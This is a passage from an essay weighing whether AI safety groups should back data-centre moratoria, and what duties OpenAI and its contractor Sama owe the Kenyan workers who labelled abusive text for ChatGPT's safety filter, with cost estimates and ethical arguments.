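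The best-known estimate of the delay comes from Arvind Narayanan, the computer scientist who changed his mind about the distraction argument. Masley reports that Narayanan estimates a one-year ban in one state would delay AI progress by about 5 to 10 hours. Masley gives no calculation, and the only assumption he states is that none of the blocked data centres gets built elsewhere. He considers this unrealistic, so he thinks the true delay is shorter.

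A simple model shows what else the number depends on. Suppose the world's AI computing power doubles in a year, from 1 unit to 2, and that progress depends on nothing else. A ban that blocks a share s of the new capacity leaves 2 − s at the end of the year. The delay is the time it takes to grow from 2 − s to 2:

Delay in years = −log₂(1 − s/2)

| Share of the world's new AI computing blocked for a year | Delay |
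|---|---|
| 0.1% | 6 hours |
| 1% | 2.6 days |
| 10% | 27 days |
| 50% | 5 months |

In this model, Narayanan's estimate of 5 to 10 hours corresponds to a state with about 0.08% to 0.16% of the world's new capacity. It could also fit a state with 1% if computing power accounts for only part of progress. A ban in a state with a tenth of the world's new capacity would matter far more, so the estimate can't apply equally to every state.

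Masley argues that the real effect on dangerous capabilities is even smaller. Frontier training happens at perhaps a dozen campuses, often far from neighbours who might object, and to his knowledge no local block has affected any of them. Restrictions elsewhere mostly make AI slower and more expensive to use, so the public has less direct experience of what the models can do while the models keep improving. He considers this a bad trade for safety.

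But the two kinds of computing aren't fully separate. A company short of capacity has to choose between serving customers and training its next model, and researchers also need computing power to test new methods. Much of the recent improvement in AI agents, though, comes from better software built around the models, which takes far less computing power to develop. A shortage would therefore slow training and research on new methods much more than work on this software.

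Investment could also fall for other reasons, and a moratorium would then block projects that would not have been built anyway. In *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers*, MacCarthy and Klaus (2026) point out that AI stocks fell sharply before the midterms because investors doubted that revenue would match spending. They cite a forecast of $7 trillion in infrastructure spending through 2030 but only $3.6 trillion in related revenue.

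Even a delay of a few hours has some expected value. Suppose again, for illustration, that the chance of extinction is 1%, and that an extra year of preparation would remove a tenth of that risk. A lasting delay of ten hours would then lower the chance of extinction by about 1 in 880,000 and avert an average of 9,400 deaths. That number is within the range of estimates for deaths from AI's 2025 emissions.

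A state moratorium's effect on other AI policy could easily be larger than the benefit of the delay itself. If a law on frontier models would also remove a tenth of the risk, a moratorium that lowered the law's chance of passing by 0.11 percentage points would cancel the benefit of a ten-hour delay, and one that raised it by the same amount would double the benefit. The value of a state moratorium for AI safety therefore depends almost entirely on its political effects.

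### Credit for the wrong measure

Masley worries about political credit because voters might see a candidate who wants to ban data centres as tougher on AI than one who wants strict rules to prevent AI catastrophes. Masley says some commentators already treat rules on models as the option friendlier to the industry.

This could happen, but the politicians leading the national campaign have also sought limits on AI development itself. Six months after proposing the moratorium, Sanders introduced a bill with Representative Greg Casar to ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI development. Krueger reports that after the midterms, Representative Yassamin Ansari called for Democrats to put a pause, regulation and a ban on superintelligence at the top of their agenda. But these are some of the most committed politicians on the subject, and Masley's worry applies more to a governor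 who adopts a popular moratorium during a campaign and then moves on.

Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy* notes that Sanders's statement on the moratorium begins with environmental concerns and electricity costs, then turns to job losses, and mentions AI safety last. A voter who read only the beginning could support the bill without learning that it also concerns catastrophic risks from AI.

### Weak statistics

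Masley also worries about credibility. People in AI safety already ask the public to believe something that sounds like science fiction. If they also repeat bad figures about water, listeners have a good reason to doubt the rest of what they say. He adds that exaggerated environmental claims often go along with the belief that AI is useless, because it is hard to see a prompt as both shockingly wasteful and a sign of dangerous power.

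Some of the figures in circulation are misleading. Masley traces the claim that data centres raised electricity bills by 267% to a wholesale price at one point on the New York grid, near a nuclear plant that had recently closed. Household bills did not rise by nearly that much.

He says that, to his knowledge, no AI safety group uses statistics like these for outreach. PauseAI's environmental page comes close when it refers to data centres that emit "billions of tons of carbon dioxide" without giving a period. The UN University's estimate for all the world's data centres in 2025 is 189 million tonnes, and at that rate they would take more than five years to emit one billion. Nothing suggests that PauseAI knew the claim was loose, but a critic could use it to discredit the group's warnings about extinction.

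This is a strong reason to check figures, but a much weaker reason to avoid the alliance. AI safety groups could join a campaign, use the International Energy Agency's numbers, and correct their partners when necessary. Corrections might annoy some partners, but a coalition that would break up over accurate statistics is probably not worth much.

### When a moratorium could work

Masley makes an exception for a national moratorium combined with strict export controls to limit China's ability to catch up. He thinks this might be good governance, and says it is the main way he could be wrong about the backlash. In the simple model, a one-year ban in a country building half of the world's new AI computing could delay progress by about five months, as long as the construction didn't move abroad. Export controls on chips are meant to prevent some of that movement.

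Even a national ban on new data centres would target AI poorly. AI accounted for about a quarter of data-centre workloads in 2025, and Asterisk argues that the Sanders bill would also cover many facilities for ordinary cloud computing. Developers could presumably keep training models in existing data centres.

Krueger thinks a moratorium on data centres isn't enough, and would restrict chips instead. He and his co-authors propose that manufacturers stop making chips that can train AI and switch to "inference-only" chips, which can run only approved models. This would target the training that worries people in AI safety and leave ordinary use alone. It would do much less for the environment, since the new chips would still need electricity and cooling. So the best restriction for one aim may do little for the other, and a coalition would have to agree on which to demand.

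AI safety groups could be most useful in helping to set the conditions for ending a moratorium. Environmental groups already know how to demand limits on water and power use, but they have less reason to insist that dangerous models be tested before construction resumes. The Sanders bill gives safety groups a way to press for such testing because, unlike New York's order, it ties the end of the ban to AI legislation.

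If the alliance turned out badly, that would support the specialisation claim that AI safety groups should leave production harms to others, but not the exclusion claim that production harms aren't AI safety problems. Masley's case rests on polls, the location of training campuses and how voters assign credit. All of these could change within a year, and it would be strange for the definition of a field to change with them. Moratoria are also a limited test case for production harms as a whole, because stopping a data centre does nothing for people already traumatised by data labour.

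## Kenyan workers who labelled abusive text for ChatGPT

Some data labour is itself AI safety work. In late 2021 OpenAI hired a contractor in Nairobi to label violent and sexual text for a filter that made ChatGPT safer. Most of the workers took home less than $2 an hour, and some described lasting distress.

The Kenyan workers' case challenges the whole practice of ranking causes. A ranking shows where extra money does the most good, but a company that injures its workers may owe them help even if the money would do more good elsewhere.

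### The contract

*OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023), an investigation for TIME magazine, is based on payslips, internal documents and interviews with four of the workers. OpenAI signed three contracts worth about $200,000 in total with Sama, which also employed Facebook's moderators. Around three dozen people worked in three teams, covering sexual abuse, hate speech and violence.

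OpenAI agreed to pay Sama $12.50 an hour. Junior labellers, who made up most of the teams, took home between $1.32 and $1.44 after tax, and the senior staff who checked their work could reach $2. A junior labeller's basic salary was about $170 a month, plus a bonus of about $70 for handling explicit material. Sama disputes much of the workers' account:

| | Workers and documents | Sama |
|---|---|---|
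| Take-home pay per hour | $1.32 to $2 | $1.46 to $3.74 |
| Passages to label per nine-hour shift | 150 to 250 | 70 |
| Counselling | Rare and unhelpful; two workers had access only to group sessions | Individual and group sessions with licensed therapists, at any time |

Sama wouldn't say which jobs paid near $3.74. It said the $12.50 also had to cover infrastructure, benefits, quality checks and team leaders. OpenAI said that it set no productivity targets and that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health care. OpenAI also said it had understood that workers could opt out without penalty and that Sama would limit their exposure to explicit content.

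All four workers said the job had scarred them mentally. One had recurring visions after reading a passage that described bestiality committed in front of a child. Four accounts from a team of about 36 are too few to establish how common such injuries were. Nobody seems to have examined the team medically, although a psychiatrist did examine Facebook's moderators.

In February 2022 Sama began a separate pilot project, collecting sexual and violent images for OpenAI. It delivered 1,400 images for $787.50, and a billing document listed some as child sexual abuse. Sama said OpenAI had added instructions about illegal categories after the pilot began. OpenAI called this a miscommunication and said it had never wanted such images and had not opened them. Sama then cancelled all its work for OpenAI, eight months ahead of schedule. Four employees said managers instead attributed the cancellation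 to TIME's investigation that month into Sama's work for Facebook. OpenAI put the final value of the contracts at about $150,000.

Most of the labellers moved to other work without the $70 bonus, and some lost their jobs. One recalled telling managers that the labelling was "a way to provide for our families".

### How labels make a model safer

A filter estimates how likely a passage is to belong to a forbidden category, such as hate speech. To train one, developers collect passages that people have labelled and adjust the filter until its estimates match the labels. The filter can then classify unlabelled text. OpenAI built its filter into ChatGPT to catch abusive answers before users saw them, and also used the labels to try to remove toxic text from training data.

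*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) explains how OpenAI built a filter of this kind. One difficulty was finding enough examples of undesired text. Only 0.04% of the user prompts the researchers sampled involved self-harm, so someone reading at random would have to read about 2,500 prompts to find one. The researchers therefore used an earlier version of the filter to pick out text that was probably abusive, or that it was unsure about, and sent this to the labellers. This method found up to 22 times as much undesired text as random sampling. It improved the filter but made the labellers' job worse, because they had to read far more disturbing material.

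Developers can also use human ratings to train a chatbot's behaviour directly. Raters compare two answers to the same question and choose the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and developers then train the chatbot to write answers that the reward model scores highly. If raters consistently choose refusals over instructions for making a bomb, the chatbot learns to refuse requests for those instructions.

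### Why a larger good may not cancel the harm

Most people think a duty not to harm others (a negative duty) is stricter than a duty to help them. Suppose a driver is taking an $8,000 donation to a malaria charity when she carelessly knocks down a cyclist. The donation would save two people, at $4,000 a life. She still has to pay for the cyclist's treatment, even if the money has to come out of the donation.

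Applied to the labellers, the argument is:

- A company that wrongfully injures its workers must stop and must repair the damage.
- Doing more good elsewhere does not cancel this duty.
- OpenAI and Sama wrongfully injured some of the labellers.
- So they owe those labellers repair, even if the same money would do more good on catastrophic risk.

This argument doesn't depend on scale, neglectedness or tractability, so someone can accept both it and the priority claim. The priority claim is about the best use of money that its owner is free to give away, which excludes money owed to an injured worker. Greaves and MacAskill allow for this by limiting the obligation to choose the best long-run option to cases where doing so violates nobody's rights.

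The easiest claim to dispute is that the injuries were wrongful. Paramedics and war reporters develop PTSD too, and few people think their employers wrong them just by hiring them. An employer does wrong if it hides the danger, or could reduce it at a reasonable cost and doesn't. If the workers are right about the quotas and the refused counselling, Sama wronged them. This is much less clear if Sama's account is right.

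### Who owes the duty

Sama has the most direct responsibility, because it set the pay and targets and arranged the counselling. But OpenAI chose the text and agreed the price, and labellers took difficult cases to its researchers. One labeller asked whether a story counted as sexual violence if the rape victim later seemed to consent, and the documents contain no reply.

OpenAI's belief that Sama was protecting the workers is a weaker excuse because OpenAI didn't check. A company that sends graphic accounts of child abuse to a contractor has good reason to ask for payslips and counselling records, or to talk to the workers. OpenAI is also more likely than Sama to be able to pay, now that Sama is winding down.

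The duty also applies to safety teams inside a laboratory, within the limits of what they control. They may have no say over wages, but they can decide how much disturbing text they need and whether invented examples would do instead. They can also ask how long any one person will spend reading the text.

An outside researcher who downloads the labelled dataset that Markov and colleagues released doesn't make anyone read abusive text, because the labelling is already finished. Refusing to use the labels would waste them without helping the labellers. Complicity becomes a more serious worry if using such datasets encourages another badly run project. A researcher who pays for new labels has the same duties as OpenAI, on a smaller scale. But someone who studies deception in language models and uses no such data has no special duty to these workers.

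So negative duties count against leaving data labour out of the field's standards, though they don't require every AI safety group to campaign on it. An ethics committee for a medical trial protects the volunteers, even though the trial is about a disease and not their safety. AI safety could likewise have rules on how its own projects treat labellers without taking responsibility for, say, lithium miners' wages.

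### What better treatment would cost

At $12.50 an hour, the $200,000 contract would cover 16,000 hours. Raising the rate by $2 an hour would have cost $32,000, or 16% of the contract. If all of that had reached the workers, the lowest take-home pay would have risen from $1.32 to $3.32 an hour. OpenAI's final figure of $150,000 would cover 12,000 hours, and the same raise would have cost $24,000.

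The figure of 16,000 hours is inferred from the price. Three dozen people would finish that many hours in about 49 shifts each, so the true total was higher if they all worked full-time from November to February. Tax would also add to the cost, but even with twice the hours and a 30% tax rate, the extra pay would cost only about $91,000.

Higher pay doesn't treat trauma, so a fuller estimate has to include measures besides pay. The table assumes 36 workers, $50 per therapy session, and a quota of 200 passages per shift, the midpoint of the range the workers reported.

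| Measure | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| $2 more an hour | 16,000 hours × $2 | $32,000 |
| 50 sessions of individual therapy each | 36 × 50 × $50 | $90,000 |
| Cutting the quota from 200 passages to 70 | 29,700 extra hours × $12.50 | $371,000 |
| Compensation at the rate Facebook's moderators are claiming | 36 × $1.1 million | $40 million |

Slowing the work down costs far more than raising pay, because it nearly triples the hours. The compensation figure is the amount the moderators have asked for. No court has awarded it, and some of the 36 labellers may not have been injured. Better pay and therapy together cost $122,000. When TIME published its investigation, OpenAI was reportedly in talks to raise money at a valuation of $29 billion, about 240,000 times as much.

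The harm looks very tractable, because a 16% increase in spending would have more than doubled junior pay. Nobody can say with similar confidence what 16% more spending would do to reduce catastrophic risk.

Still, a low price doesn't by itself overturn the priority claim. Spending $32,000 on bednets saves eight people, at $4,000 a life. Spending it on AI safety averts between two and three deaths, on Greaves and MacAskill's guess with a 0.1% risk of catastrophe. Dividing it among the labellers would have given each about $890, a large sum for them, but it is hard to argue that this does more good than saving eight lives.

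The low price matters more for deciding who should act. An outside donor can't rewrite OpenAI's contracts, so to raise labellers' pay the donor would have to fund a union, a lawsuit or a campaign for a new law, any of which could take years and fail. OpenAI could have raised it by changing one figure in its contracts. How tractable the problem is therefore depends heavily on who is spending the money, and a laboratory that leaves data labour to others leaves it to people much worse placed to fix it.

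Fairwork (2025) put Sama's Kenyan workforce at more than 3,000. Paying each worker $2 more an hour for 2,000 hours a year would cost about $12 million annually, which is a lot for a charity but very little for clients such as Meta and Microsoft.

### The consequentialist reply

Consequentialists judge actions only by their results, so many of them would deny that the duty to repair matters in itself. They could add that the filter kept abusive text away from a huge number of ChatGPT users, which may have done far more good than the labelling did harm.

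But the filter's benefits don't justify the low pay, because OpenAI could have had the same filter for $232,000. A consequentialist would ask where the $32,000 went instead. If OpenAI had spent it on bednets, a strict consequentialist would have to approve, as they would of any other company that underpaid its staff and gave the savings to an effective charity. Many people would take that as a reason to reject consequentialism. That objection probably doesn't matter here, since nothing suggests that OpenAI saved the money for a better cause.

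A harder case is a small non-profit that already spends its whole budget on safety. If it has $200,000 and pays $14.50 an hour instead of $12.50, it gets about 14% fewer labels and perhaps a slightly worse filter. People who take negative duties seriously should accept that loss. Most of them would make an exception if the missing labels were likely to lead to thousands of deaths, but that is very unlikely with a chatbot filter.

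### Consent and local alternatives

Another reply is that the labellers agreed to the work and were better off with it. Their reaction to losing it supports this. But in *Exploitation* (1996), Alan Wertheimer argues that a deal can be exploitative even when both sides consent and benefit. For example, a tow-truck driver who charges someone stranded in a snowstorm ten times the normal price takes advantage of them, even if they gladly pay.

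OpenAI had no duty to hire anyone in Nairobi, and the labellers would have had less money if it had hired nobody. It seems odd, then, that hiring them on poor terms could be worse than ignoring them. Matt Zwolinski makes a related argument in *Sweatshops, Choice, and Exploitation* (2007), that outsiders should be very reluctant to take away an option that poor workers have chosen.

However, someone who is free not to offer a deal can still be wrong to offer it on bad terms. Joe Horton's *The All or Nothing Problem* (2017) describes two children trapped in a collapsing building. A passer-by would be badly hurt by going in, so she is allowed to stay outside. But if she goes in and can save both children without being hurt any more, it would be wrong to save only one. Similarly, OpenAI didn't have to commission the labels, but once it did, it could have offered much better terms for very little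 more money.

The facts also don't support the reply well enough. The minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi was $1.52 an hour, more than a junior labeller took home, though tax may explain part of the difference. The labelling paid better than Sama's other work only because of the bonus for explicit material.

Consent also requires knowing what the job is. Berhane Gebrekidan told CBS News that she thought she had been hired as a translator, but she ended up reviewing images of dismembered bodies. The labellers who wanted to keep the OpenAI work knew what the text was like, so their consent counts for more. But people who agree to a dangerous job don't thereby agree to its avoidable dangers, just as a builder who agrees to work on a roof hasn't agreed to work without a harness.

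Zwolinski's worry about lost jobs is realistic, though. In 2026, according to the AI Incident Database, Sama's workers reported seeing nudity, sex and bank cards in material from Meta's smart glasses. The reports led to lawsuits and regulatory inquiries. Meta paused the work and then ended the contract, which led to mass layoffs at Sama that year. A client that ends a contract after a scandal may stop one harm and cause another. But these clients left after bad publicity, and they would have been much less likely to leave over a 16% price rise.

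### Offsetting

A developer might accept that it did harm and offer to make up for it elsewhere, as airlines do when they pay for carbon removal. This can work for carbon because a company that emits a tonne and removes a tonne soon afterwards leaves the climate almost as it would have been, so hardly anyone suffers.

Trauma is different because it has already happened to a particular person. If OpenAI injured a labeller in Nairobi and then paid for a clinic in Manila, the total amount of suffering in the world might fall, but the labeller would still be ill. The filter's benefits to users don't offset the injury for the same reason. A company can meet its duty to injured workers only by helping them, for instance by paying for their treatment and lost earnings. Donations to AI safety can be admirable, but they don't meet this duty because the money goes to other people.

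### Pay and organising since 2023

Conditions at Sama improved in some ways after the OpenAI contract, but not by much. Fairwork gave the firm 3 points out of 10 in 2025, down from 5 in 2023. In August 2025, Sama's lowest salary in Kenya rose to 30,805 shillings a month, about $238, or $1.22 an hour for a 45-hour week. That is almost exactly what a junior labeller on the OpenAI contract earned four years earlier in basic pay and explicit-content bonus, although most of the newer work is presumably less disturbing.

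Sama said it based its pay on a recognised living-wage method, but Fairwork found that Sama had left out the cost of feeding workers' dependants. Some workers waited unpaid between contracts, a practice known as benching. But Sama now counts wellness sessions as paid time and includes work-related mental illness in its injury policy. Fairwork interviewed only 32 workers, partly because Sama denied it site access, and people with complaints may have been more likely to volunteer.

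Sama also adopted a policy on workers' right to join a union, but it had not recognised any independent workers' body, and workers told Fairwork they were afraid to organise. Organising has grown outside the firm. *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (Koebler, 2026) describes the Data Labelers Association's campaign for better pay, mental health services and an end to strict non-disclosure agreements. Its secretary general, Michael Geoffrey Asia, used to annotate pornography for eight hours a day and then work a second job writing messages for AI sex chatbots. He developed insomnia and PTSD. The non-disclosure agreements are also relevant to consent, because they prevent workers from warning future applicants about the job.

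Workers are also using the law in new ways. Fairwork reports that 35 of them have challenged the Kenyan bill that could limit outsourcing firms' liability. AllAfrica's *Une multinationale française mise en accusation par plusieurs associations* (2026) reports that a French union and two Kenyan organisations served formal notice on the outsourcing company Teleperformance in September 2026 over conditions at its Kenyan subsidiary. Targeting the parent company could help when a local employer has no money left to pay compensation.

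### Expert raters and AI-generated feedback

As models improve, developers need people who can judge harder answers, such as legal arguments or code. These raters earn far more than Sama's labellers did, but their pay isn't secure either. Contractors at Mercor, a firm that recruits people to train AI, told Business Insider that the $16 an hour paid on one project was particularly low, when some had earned up to $60 on others. One said the project paid $5 less than an earlier one for the same tasks. They had considered a boycott but couldn't afford one.

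Clients can also leave quickly. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI began phasing out its work with the labelling firm Scale AI days after Meta invested billions of dollars in the firm. However, OpenAI had already been reducing its reliance on Scale AI.

AI can replace some of the human work. In *Constitutional AI*, a method Anthropic published in 2022, a model compares answers using a list of written principles, and its choices replace some human ratings. AI can also reduce the number of human labels needed to train filters. Markov and colleagues used GPT-3 to invent posts about self-harm, which helped when they had few real examples, but adding a large amount of unchecked synthetic text made the filter worse.

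Later models could do more of the labelling themselves. *Advancing Content Moderation* (2024) found that general-purpose models such as GPT-4o detected violence and adult content better than OpenAI's specialised moderation model. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) gives a model a platform's written rules and has it label each post and rate its own confidence. If this works well enough, a page of rules could replace thousands of labelled examples.

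That would spare many people from reading abusive text, though some of them would lose their income. Developers would still need people to check the results, and would probably send them the cases that were hardest for the model. A smaller team might then spend its whole day on the most disturbing and ambiguous material. Developers could prevent this by dividing the hard cases among many reviewers and limiting how long each spends on them.
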